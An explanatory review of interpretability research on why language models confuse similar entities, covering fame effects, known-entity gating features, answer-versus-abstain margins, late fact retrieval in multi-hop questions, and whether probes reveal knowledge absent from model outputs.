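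The difference counts against the fame explanation in all eight settings. Questions with at least one scientist in the top 1% for fame were also easier. GPT-5.2 at high thinking made errors on 5.1% of them, compared with 10.9% of the rest.

This comparison is correlational. Fame may make a model more likely to give a person's name by mistake, but the comparison could hide this effect because fame also makes the model more likely to have stored facts about that person, including the one that rules them out. For example, a model is more likely to have stored the fact that Einstein won a Nobel Prize than the fact that an obscure chemist won a regional medal.

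Cases where a model answers only one of the two check questions correctly partly separate them. In these cases, the model has given the same answer about both scientists, so its stated facts don't favor either one. A preference for famous names should show up here, but the models chose the more famous scientist only 45% to 50% of the time. A simple fame prior therefore doesn't explain these choices. A useful further test would be to restrict the main comparison to questions where the model answered both check questions correctly.

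Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts are associations between a particular person and a particular kind of attribute, such as an award or a university. This is plausible. Among the ten questions that every setting got wrong, five concern education, three concern awards and two concern offices or occupations. On one of these, about political office, the models chose François Arago over the better-known Joseph-Louis Lagrange. Relation-specific association is the remaining explanation after fame failed to account for the errors, but it still needs a direct test because the researchers didn't measure how strongly the training text links each scientist to the attribute in question.

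The check questions offer a little more support for the idea that a tempting candidate remains an option until something rules it out. Errors were more common when a model missed the fact that excludes the wrong scientist than when it missed the fact about the right one. Missing either fact leaves the two scientists tied, so logic alone doesn't explain the difference. However, the gap was only 2 to 7 percentage points in five of the eight settings, and the largest gaps, for Gemini, are based on fewer than 50 questions in each group.

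### Popular wrong answers to open questions

Other research seems to suggest the opposite. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page about it. When ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) answered incorrectly, about 40% to 70% of its answers were more popular than the correct one, depending on the subject. About 20% to 40% of the wrong answers appeared with the entity in the question on more Wikipedia pages than the correct answer did.

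These percentages need a baseline. If wrong and right answers came at random from the same pool, about half of the wrong ones would be more popular, so 40% is no sign of a bias towards popular answers. ChatGPT's median figures show how much depends on the subject:

| Question | Language editions for the right answer | Language editions for ChatGPT's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who directed the film? | 21 | 5 |
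| Who performed the song? | 31.5 | 39 |
| Where was the player born? | 75 | 186 |

For films, the typical wrong answer was much less popular than the right one, which matches the pattern in Scientist QA. The preference for popular answers is clear in the birthplaces, where 69% to 79% of wrong answers across the other five models were more popular than the right one. However, the models' accuracy on birthplaces was only 4% to 35%, and ChatGPT gave a small set of cities repeatedly. A large city is a sensible guess when the birthplace is unknown, so many of these errors are probably inventions rather than conflations. Ni and colleagues didn't check whether the models could state the right birthplace under another prompt.

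The question format could account for some of the remaining difference. In open answering, a name competes with the whole vocabulary, and a popular name has an advantage because it fits so many contexts. Forced choice removes much of that advantage by putting both names in the prompt. The answer then depends on which name the model connects more strongly with the description. But the studies also differ in their models, subjects and measures of popularity, so the format may not be the main reason. Asking the Scientist QA questions without the two names would isolate the format's effect, provided that the description and constraint still identified one person.

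Ni and colleagues found that, among wrong answers about films and songs, the models gave higher probability to those that appeared more often alongside the film or song, even after controlling for the popularity of each. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.66. For example, a model might confidently name a film's producer when asked for its director. The effect disappeared for birthplaces, perhaps because players and their home towns seldom appear together. The researchers describe their findings as correlational, and counting shared pages measures how closely two entities are linked but not whether one is the other's director or producer.

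### Musk in place of Ganor

The evidence so far concerns training data and outputs. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens inside the model. Its method converts the residual stream at the last position into a score for every word, as Geva and colleagues did with the subject's vector, and keeps the highest-scoring concepts. To measure how these concepts depend on the prompt, it replaces the prompt word that most supports one concept and records how much the probability of another falls.

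In one of their examples, the prompt describes Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur who founded several companies. In the final layer, the concepts cluster around "Musk", and the model gives Elon Musk a much higher probability than Elon Ganor. The description fits both men to some extent, but Musk appears far more often in training text.

This looks like overshadowing inside the model, but the published map for Ganor shows only the final layer, so it can't show at which layer Musk began to dominate. Bhatia and colleagues show this kind of shift with a different example, the word "bank" in a prompt about a river. In Qwen3-0.6B, the right meaning is still decodable at layer 15, where "river" and "water" dominate. By layers 23 and 27, "money" and "finance" have replaced them, and the model answers with the wrong meaning.

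The researchers score each layer by the share of the vector's alignment that goes to concepts fitting the context. In the final layer, this score had a correlation of −0.86 with the error rate. This correlation is less informative than its size suggests, because the final vector determines the logits and the score measures how well that vector matches the same output directions. The score and the error rate should therefore be closely related almost by construction. A score from the middle layers would better test whether an early drift predicts the error.

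Replacing words in the prompt shows which words affect the output, but not whether the drift from "river" to "money" causes the wrong answer, because the researchers didn't reverse the drift and measure what changed. They also didn't ask the models separate questions about Ganor, and models this small (135 million to about 1 billion parameters) may not have stored any facts about him. If so, naming Musk is still a conflation, but the model lacked the facts to avoid it.

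### New names that resemble old ones

Besides frequency, overlap in how a model stores similar entities could also strengthen the wrong association. If their representations overlap, learning about one entity could change the model's answers about another. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* by teaching Qwen2.5-1.5B the countries of made-up places.

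Some of the new places had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena). Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The facts and the training were otherwise the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both conditions. The researchers then tested the model on facts that it had reliably known before and that were not in the training set.

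After training on a million new facts, accuracy on the old facts fell by 39 percentage points when the new facts used realistic names and by no more than 4 when they used identifiers. The number of new facts alone can't explain this difference, and neither can the habit of answering questions about unfamiliar places, because both were the same in the two conditions.

The researchers also made names of intermediate similarity by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of an identifier. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's vectors for each kind of name resembled its vectors for real cities. Then they taught it 10,000 facts of each kind:

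| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. Each subject has a vector k, its key in a different sense from Hu and colleagues' keys, and each answer has an output direction u. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of any answer y for Milan by:

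η × ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

The learning rate η sets the size of the training step, and ū is the average direction of the answers the model currently predicts. The angle brackets are dot products, which measure how much two vectors point the same way. The last term is the overlap between the two names. Suppose a training step raises the score for Greece by 1 point for Bergadena. At an overlap of 0.3, it also raises the score for Greece by 0.3 points for Milan. If Italy leads Greece by 2 points for Milan, seven such steps are enough to make the model place Milan in Greece. At an overlap of 0.01, it would take more than 200 steps.

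When new facts involve many different countries, their effects partly cancel out, so the full theory treats the combined effect as random noise. The amount of noise depends on the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. The model still gives the old answer if that answer's lead is too large for the noise to erase.

The theory correctly predicts the order of the four conditions, but not the size of the effects. Using the similarities in the table, a million identifiers should cause about 40 times as much interference as 10,000 realistic names (1,000,000 × 0.45² against 10,000 × 0.71²), but they caused less forgetting. This mismatch may arise because much of the measured similarity is common to all vectors and plays no part in storing facts. The researchers present the theory as predicting only the order.

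Changing the names changed how much the model forgot, so the names caused the difference. Which property of the names mattered is less certain, because the realistic ones resembled real cities in spelling, in seeming to be places and in their internal vectors all at once. The vectors for the old places also moved more during training on realistic names, by about 11% compared with 5% for identifiers, but this is a correlation and could be a by-product of the forgetting. The measure of forgetting also counts every wrong answer, not only those where the model gave a real city the country it had just learned for a similar name.

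The identifiers and the realistic names appeared equally often, so frequency alone doesn't explain these results. Two entities can also interfere because the model represents them alike. Earlier studies found such overlap in the vectors for some names and in single neurons for others. The scientists in TrapQA have similar profiles, not similar names, so the experiment doesn't show that overlap causes those errors. It also doesn't show that the old facts are gone. Kaplan and colleagues note that fine-tuning may have damaged the model's access to a fact while leaving the fact in the weights, in which case another prompt might still elicit it.

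## Why does the model answer instead of stopping or checking?

A strong association can explain why the wrong name outscores the right one, but not why the model outputs a name at all. A chat model could instead write "I don't know", or in principle retrieve the distinguishing fact and reject the leading candidate. In *gating*, an internal signal determines whether the model outputs a candidate answer, replaces it or withholds it. The best-understood gate depends on whether the model recognizes the entity in the question.

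### A gate for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this gate with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few *features* from a list of many thousands:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction, each a is the strength of that feature in x, and b is a constant. Training penalizes the autoencoder both for reconstructing x badly and for using many features, so most strengths are zero. A single feature then often matches something a person can recognize, and its direction can serve as a steering vector.

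The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Then they looked for features that were active at the end of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse, across all four types of entity. One feature responded to the film "12 Angry Men" and the song "Yellow Submarine", and another to the made-up titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

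Steering with these features changed whether the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model answered. On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost every time, while removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly and, in one example, made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The steering vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream's own vector, so these were strong interventions.

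The unknown-entity feature influences how much the model retrieves as well as whether it declines to answer. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the feature on a familiar name, the heads that extract attributes attended less to that name.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and pushes the model towards an apology. Features for familiar entities and topics suppress that group. Haiku declined to answer when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, because the name was unfamiliar, but answered "basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. But activating the unknown-name features on the Jordan question did not make Haiku decline to answer, so those features are only part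 of the mechanism.

Recognizing a name can also lead the model to give a wrong answer. When the researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That paper is by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, so the answer is a conflation. For a less famous researcher, Haiku said it could not name a paper with confidence. Several known-entity features were active for Karpathy, although more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. This is causal evidence that recognizing Karpathy's name contributed to Haiku answering instead of declining. But the researchers don't report asking Haiku separately who wrote the paper, so it may not have been able to state the distinguishing fact.

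### A familiar entity with the wrong attribute

These findings suggest why a model might not stop before a conflation, although neither study tested this. A gate that responds to familiar entities does not check whether an attribute belongs to them. Fermi and Einstein are both famous, so their names would suppress the "can't answer" features even when the model was about to choose the wrong man. Such a gate would stop many made-up answers about unknown people but few conflations between well-known ones. This might also help explain why refusal training fails on associated hallucinations, which come from a real association with a familiar entity.

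Evidence from Polish models suggests that a model can recognize an entity and still be wrong about it. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters to describe 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. In every model, a probe separated the famous athletes from the obscure ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. Yet even under a lenient standard, the smallest model described only six of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, and the largest described 33. In one typical error, the footballer Robert Lewandowski was credited with a world championship he never won.

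The probe was much worse at decoding whether an answer about a famous athlete was right. Its AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93 across the eight comparisons with enough data, and each comparison had only 42 athletes. The models also hardly used familiarity to decide whether to answer. Across 2,520 answers, including those about invented athletes, they refused twice and hedged once. Brzezinka did not use check questions, so many of the errors may simply reflect missing knowledge.

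In a small experiment, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model's most likely location for the Eiffel Tower was Paris in English but Dubai in Arabic. The experimenter added the features specific to the Arabic Eiffel Tower prompt to a prompt about an invented tower, which raised the probability of "Dubai" from 2.8% to 7.5%. The features therefore transferred a false association to the new name, even though the model gave the right location in English. Similarly, features from the English prompt about Michael Jordan made "basketball" the top answer for Michael Batkin, raising its probability from 3.4% to 12.5%.

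These transfers don't isolate familiarity. The experimenter added thousands of features in the Jordan test, and some may represent basketball. Removing the 106 features that three known people shared had less effect than removing random features, which suggests that recognition in this model does not depend on a small common set. The model was also a base model without chat training, so it had no default refusal to switch off.

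Researchers could test this inference directly by asking open questions about pairs of familiar entities and allowing the model to answer "I don't know". They would include a question only if the model passes the check questions for it. They could then compare how active the known-entity and "can't answer" features are before correct answers and before conflations, for equally familiar entities. If the gate depends only on familiarity, each feature should be about equally active in both cases. Weakening the known-entity features should also make the model withhold correct answers and conflations at similar rates.

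The test might instead show that the "can't answer" features are more active before a conflation. The gate would then contain some information about the attribute but respond too weakly. Ferrando and colleagues found a hint of such information in an older chat model, Gemma 2B. Among the questions it answered, one feature's activity separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The wrong answers included mistakes of every kind, and the researchers did not report whether steering with this feature makes the model decline to answer.

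### The margin between answering and declining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how close a model comes to declining. They divided the vocabulary into tokens that begin expressions such as "I don't know" or "insufficient evidence", and all other tokens. Their *commit-abstain margin* compares the strongest token from each group at the end of the prompt:

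Δ(x) = highest answering logit − highest abstaining logit

If the margin is zero or more, the model prefers to answer. The sign of the margin matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases.

Like the logits themselves, the margin is a sum of contributions:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x)

Each v is the contribution of one attention head or MLP sublayer, and κ covers the rest, such as the contribution of the input token. Suppose κ is zero, the earlier layers add 7 points and the later layers subtract 4. The margin is then 3, so the model answers even though the later layers pushed towards abstaining.

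The researchers tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three kinds of unanswerable question: those with no definitive answer, those with a passage that did not contain the answer, and those that required several documents, one of which was missing. The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. The models therefore often answered even though their activations contained usable information about whether a question had an answer.

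To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on every attention head and MLP sublayer. They trained all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They repeated the training twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close them. They counted a component as part of the circuit if its gate stayed open despite pressure to close or stayed closed despite pressure to open. The circuit contained a median of 5.2% of components.

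Components that promote answering tended to appear earlier in the network than those that promote abstaining. When a model wrongly answered, the margin in favor of answering kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers. When it correctly abstained, the margin rose at first but fell sharply after about 80%. Amplifying the abstaining components by up to three times reduced wrong answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrong abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Many wrong answers remained even when the researchers amplified these components a thousand times, whereas extreme amplification of the answering components almost eliminated wrong abstentions.

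Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the signal to abstain comes late and is often too weak to reverse the earlier push to answer. But removing the answering components made the models answer more often, changing 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. This result doesn't fit a simple account in which one group of components favors answering and another favors abstaining. The researchers explain that the answering components also help the model distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, which would make "answering components" a poor description of what they do.

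All three benchmarks concern questions that the model should not answer, and the researchers state that wrong answers to answerable questions are outside their scope. The margin is also a poor detector of conflation because the right and wrong names both count as answering tokens. In the made-up Fermi example, "Albert" has a logit of 15 and "Enrico" has 14. If the strongest abstaining token has 11, the margin is 4. If the two names swap logits, the model answers correctly, but the margin is still 4. A stronger abstention signal could make the model decline the question, but choosing Fermi requires comparing the two names.

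### Retrieving the fact in time

That comparison can affect the first word of the answer only if the model retrieves the distinguishing fact while enough layers remain to use it. If the model retrieves the fact later, it can only contradict an answer it has already started. This may be what happened when GPT-3.5 contradicted itself about Walt Disney's birthday.

The Fermi question seems to require the model to first connect special relativity with Einstein and then use "did not" to exclude him. Researchers have studied a similar problem with *two-hop questions*, where the answer to one question is needed to answer another. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first retrieve John Lennon, the *bridge entity*, and then his wife, Yoko Ono.

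In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced these steps in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They inserted vectors from the two-hop prompt into another prompt that makes the model describe whatever entity a vector represents. Lennon usually became readable in the early layers, at the end of "Imagine". Ono became readable in later layers, at the end of the prompt.

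The researchers also examined two-hop failures where the model had answered both single-hop questions correctly. In the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered the two-hop question correctly and at layer 11.9 when it answered incorrectly. In two of the six models, however, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

Biran and colleagues used *back-patching* to test whether the model was running out of layers. They copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, then ran the rest of the model again. This gives the model more layers to work with but no new information. In 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position, back-patching produced the right answer for at least one pair of layers.

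This is good causal evidence that the model had the needed facts but didn't use them in time. The test is lenient, though, because a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and success with any one pair was enough. The result shows that many failures were repairable, but it doesn't show that lateness caused all of them.

Later work suggests why the upper layers can't always complete the second step. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. The model learned every fact individually, but only some of them appeared in two-hop questions during training. It could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been used in other two-hop questions, but its accuracy stayed near chance if that fact had only appeared alone.

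The lower layers had found the bridge entity in both cases. But when the model learned a fact alone, its lower layers produced the answer, so the upper layers only had to convert that answer into output and never learned to look up the fact from a bridge entity. Passing the vectors through the same layers a second time largely solved the problem. A model can therefore give a fact when asked directly even though the layers that need it for a longer question can't retrieve it.

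*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a similar pattern in much larger models. After fine-tuning on invented facts, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two of them without writing out the intermediate step, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one from ordinary training.

The order of the steps is also less fixed than the 2024 account implies. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, gave GPT-J and Llama 3 8B questions with up to four hops. On four-hop questions that Llama answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the end of the prompt at an average of layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity did at the subject (layer 5.6). This reversal did not appear on two-hop questions. They propose that early layers recall many related entities at once, including likely answers, and that later layers select among them.

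If conflation works in a similar way, "Einstein" could gain an early lead through association before the model has used the constraint. The model would then have to retrieve the distinguishing fact in time, and the fact would have to be strong enough to overturn that lead. This would combine the timing explanation with overshadowing, but Liu and colleagues did not study conflations. Knowing the separate facts was often not enough in their tests, where Llama failed 41% of the two-hop questions and 59% of the four-hop questions for which it answered every single-hop part correctly.

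### Newer models and extra tokens

Models can be bad at combining facts even when they don't have to recall any. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years, told them that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing would score 33.3%. After training on a trillion tokens, transformers with 8 billion parameters scored about 50%, and most of this advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

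Frontier models have become much better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got only 34% of the three-hop questions right. Its thinking could not be switched off directly, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores.

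Much of the remaining difficulty seems to be recall. When Greenblatt put tables with all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly. But the model could have solved the task by matching text, as with the profiles in Scientist QA.

Opus 4 and Gemini got their scores with meaningless *filler tokens*, the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. Without them, Gemini's two-hop score was 46%. Filler gives the model more positions to process the question, but not more layers in sequence, because a layer can use only what lower layers have produced at earlier positions. The improvement therefore suggests that running out of layers is not the whole problem.

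Written reasoning removes the deadline more directly, because a fact the model has written down re-enters the network at the first layer, so every layer can use it. This helps only if the model writes the relevant fact before it commits to a name.

Researchers have not yet tested whether timing causes conflations, since most of this work uses questions that require a chain of facts rather than a choice between two similar entities. They could use back-patching to test this on TrapQA questions for which an open model passes both check questions. They would choose the pair of layers on one set of questions and apply it to another, with patches from unrelated prompts as a control. If the model's answer changed from the wrong scientist to the right one more often than in the control, late retrieval would be part of the cause. If the model still named the wrong scientist, the extra layers may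 have strengthened the misleading association as much as the distinguishing fact.

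## Does a correct probe reading show that the model knew?

Suppose a model answers "Einstein" to the Fermi question while a probe on its activations reads "Einstein excluded". Researchers have found this pattern on several tasks, and some call it *hidden knowledge*. The pattern does not necessarily show that the model knew the right answer, because a probe is a separate program that learns from labelled examples, and it may be reading information that the model's logits also contain.

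### The case for hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For one question, they take every possible pair of a right answer and a plausible wrong answer. If S is some way of scoring answers, then:

K = (pairs in which S ranks the right answer higher) / (all pairs)

K is 1 if every right answer outranks every wrong one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random.

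They compared two kinds of score. *External* scores use only the model's output probabilities. The researchers tried three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model approves the answer when asked to judge it. The *internal* score comes from a linear probe that reads the activations after the model has processed both question and answer. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external one.

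The test used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, as between a K of 0.5 and a K of 0.7, for example. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

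One of their examples is a conflation. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, Gemma gave these scores:

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of approving it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
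| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe scores both right answers above all four wrong ones, so it ranks all eight right-wrong pairs correctly, although Gemma would usually answer "BMW". However, the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right. If used as a yes-or-no judge, it would reject all six candidates, including the two right ones.

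On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples. The figure falls to 7.2% when the count includes only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%. Luck probably explains few of these cases. The published counts imply that the models gave more than 200 different answers to a typical question about a spouse, so random scores would seldom rank the right one first. Luck could matter more for questions where the models gave only a few different answers.

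The probe also can't have been measuring only how likely the model was to give each answer. In its training examples, the right answer was the model's top choice and the wrong one came from more random sampling. A probe that had learned to favour likely answers would have ranked the correct answers that the model didn't produce low.

In practice, picking the answer with the highest probe score out of 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates. The models also had to answer immediately, and thinking first might have recovered some of the missing answers, as it did for many of the facts Calderon and colleagues tested.

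An earlier experiment gave similar evidence. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose one. Using the probe made little difference on trivia questions that Mistral 7B usually got right, but it raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some of the groups where the model showed no preference for the right answer. These included questions on which the model mostly repeated one wrong answer and only occasionally gave the right one. They conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still consistently generate a wrong one.

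Part of that gain comes from how the groups are defined. When a model gives the same wrong answer to a question at least half the time, a majority vote is always wrong, so any method that sometimes picks a different answer will do better. Picking one of the 30 answers at random is a fairer baseline.

### Bindings that a probe can read when the model answers wrongly

Both studies test facts from training, so nobody can be certain what the model stored. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, avoid this problem by putting the facts in the prompt. Each prompt lists eight entities (ordinary nouns) and gives each one an obligation (an action word). For example, it might pair "door" with "paint" and "lamp" with "move". The list is followed by 64 random tokens and then a query such as "The task for door is:". The pairs change with every prompt, so the model can't answer from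 facts it learned in training.

The researchers tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they trained probes at the last token of the query to predict the right obligation, chose the best layer on a separate set of prompts, and measured the probe's accuracy on 200 more. They focused on the prompts that the model itself got wrong. Two models made too few errors to measure. For the other 14, the probe's accuracy on those errors averaged 0.196 above the 0.125 expected from guessing among the eight obligations in the prompt.

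The probe therefore read the right binding on about 32% of the errors, ranging from 8% for Pythia-410M to 65% for OPT-1.3B. These figures are averages, so they don't show which errors occurred despite a readable binding.

A probe could in principle beat the baseline without reading any binding, by detecting which obligations appear in the prompt or favouring the most recent one. To test this, the researchers kept the list the same and asked about each of the eight entities in turn. A probe that only detected words or their order would name the same obligation all eight times and be right once, for an accuracy of 0.125. The actual probes averaged 0.371 above that, and 15 of the 16 were above the baseline. Since only the queried entity changed, the probe's reading must depend on which entity the query names.

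This test covers all eight queries, including those the model answers correctly, so it shows what the probe reads in general rather than on errors specifically. The main result also held in a second version of the experiment, which used four pairs, no random tokens and eight additional models. The probe was right on 47% to 80% of the errors in that version, against a baseline of 25%. But in prompts where a later instruction replaced an obligation, its accuracy on errors was close to the baseline.

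Ravulapalli and colleagues also used disagreements between probe and model to flag errors, and found that steering a model towards the probe's reading made it more accurate. The information can therefore affect the output, but this finding doesn't explain why the model gave the wrong answer without steering.

### The same information may be in the logits

In a follow-up, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, explain why a probe that succeeds on a model's errors does not show that the model withheld anything from its output. Their argument is a small counterexample. Let Z be the right answer, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and suppose the model's final vector R records it perfectly, so R = Z. The model converts R into two logits, one for each answer:

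S = (0, Z − 2)

| Right answer | Logit for "0" | Logit for "1" | Model's answer | Probe on R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 (right) | 0 (right) |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 (right) |

The model always answers 0, and the probe is right whenever the model is wrong. But the logits also show the correct answer, because the logit for "1" is −2 when the correct answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. Adding 1.5 to that logit would make the model right every time.

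The general rule is:

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

Here Ẑ is the model's answer, and H is the uncertainty about Z that remains once the final vector, the logits or the answer is known. The model computes the logits from the vector and the answer from the logits, so each step can lose information about Z but cannot add any. In the counterexample, the uncertainty is 0 bits given the vector, 0 bits given the logits and 1 bit given the answer, so all the information about Z is lost when the model picks the highest logit.

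Comparing a probe's reading with the model's answer leaves out the logits, which the model computes from the final vector and uses to choose its answer. To show that the logits lack the distinguishing information, researchers need to train one decoder on the final vector and another on the logits, and find that the first does better on the same prompts.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this with Pythia-1.4B, using six pairs per prompt and wording that neither decoder had seen in training. They compared the decoders by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most. On 193 errors from late in the model's training, they found no advantage for the final vector. The log loss was 0.007 lower for the logits, with a 95% interval from 0.179 lower to 0.162 higher.

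This is a weak test, as the researchers acknowledge. The decoders had only 20 training examples for each obligation, and they identified the right one on 14.0% (final vector) and 18.1% (logits) of the errors. Picking one of the six obligations in the prompt at random would give 16.7%. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe's failure to train is not evidence that information is absent, so these low scores don't show that the model lacked the right obligation.

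In a separate set of 400 prompts, a probe at a selected layer did better, identifying the right obligation in 225 of the model's 272 errors. In 147 of those 225 cases, the model gave the right obligation less than one-sixth of the probability, so that answer was usually not a close second. A trained decoder might still recover the right answer from the pattern of logits, but nobody has shown this for these errors. The held-out comparison also covers only the step from the final vector to the logits, while the most successful probes read earlier layers. Information could become harder to read between those layers and the last one.

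On another task, the logits did match the probes. Six models had to track a variable through a short Python program and give its value. When a model answered incorrectly, a probe often recovered the right value, but it did not do better than the logits for any of the six. The value it recovered was the model's second-ranked answer in 29% to 41% of cases.

The counterexample also weakens the evidence from *Inside-Out*. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three, and none of them was trained on examples, while the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions. If Gemma gives "BMW" a high score for almost any vehicle, a decoder trained on the output probabilities could learn to correct for that. Some of the 40% gap may therefore come from training a decoder rather than from access to the activations.

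### A verdict on the wrong side of a threshold

The counterexample resembles a real case. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single edit that made it false or unsupported. The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%.

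A probe, always tested on a type of argument that was not in its training set, separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964. The model's *logit margin*, the logit for YES minus the logit for NO, reached 0.887 without a trained probe. The margin tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for valid and invalid conclusions alike, by 4.6 standard deviations on average. Because the model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, it answered YES for all of them.

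Suppose the margin is 3.5 for a valid conclusion and 2.4 for an invalid one. The model answers YES to both. It would get both right if it answered YES only when the margin was above 2.93, which is about where the researchers set the threshold. They fitted the threshold on 29 types of argument and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for each type. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

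Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, raising accuracy to about 81%. The examples moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, but the order of the conclusions stayed similar (correlation 0.79). The examples therefore seem to have mainly shifted the threshold rather than improved the model's logic.

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a model's answers carry no information about what is true:

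| Situation | Probe | Logit margin | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | accurate | accurate | a better threshold |
| Concealed | accurate | close to guessing | a method that uses the activations |
| Absent | close to guessing | close to guessing | nothing that a linear probe can supply |

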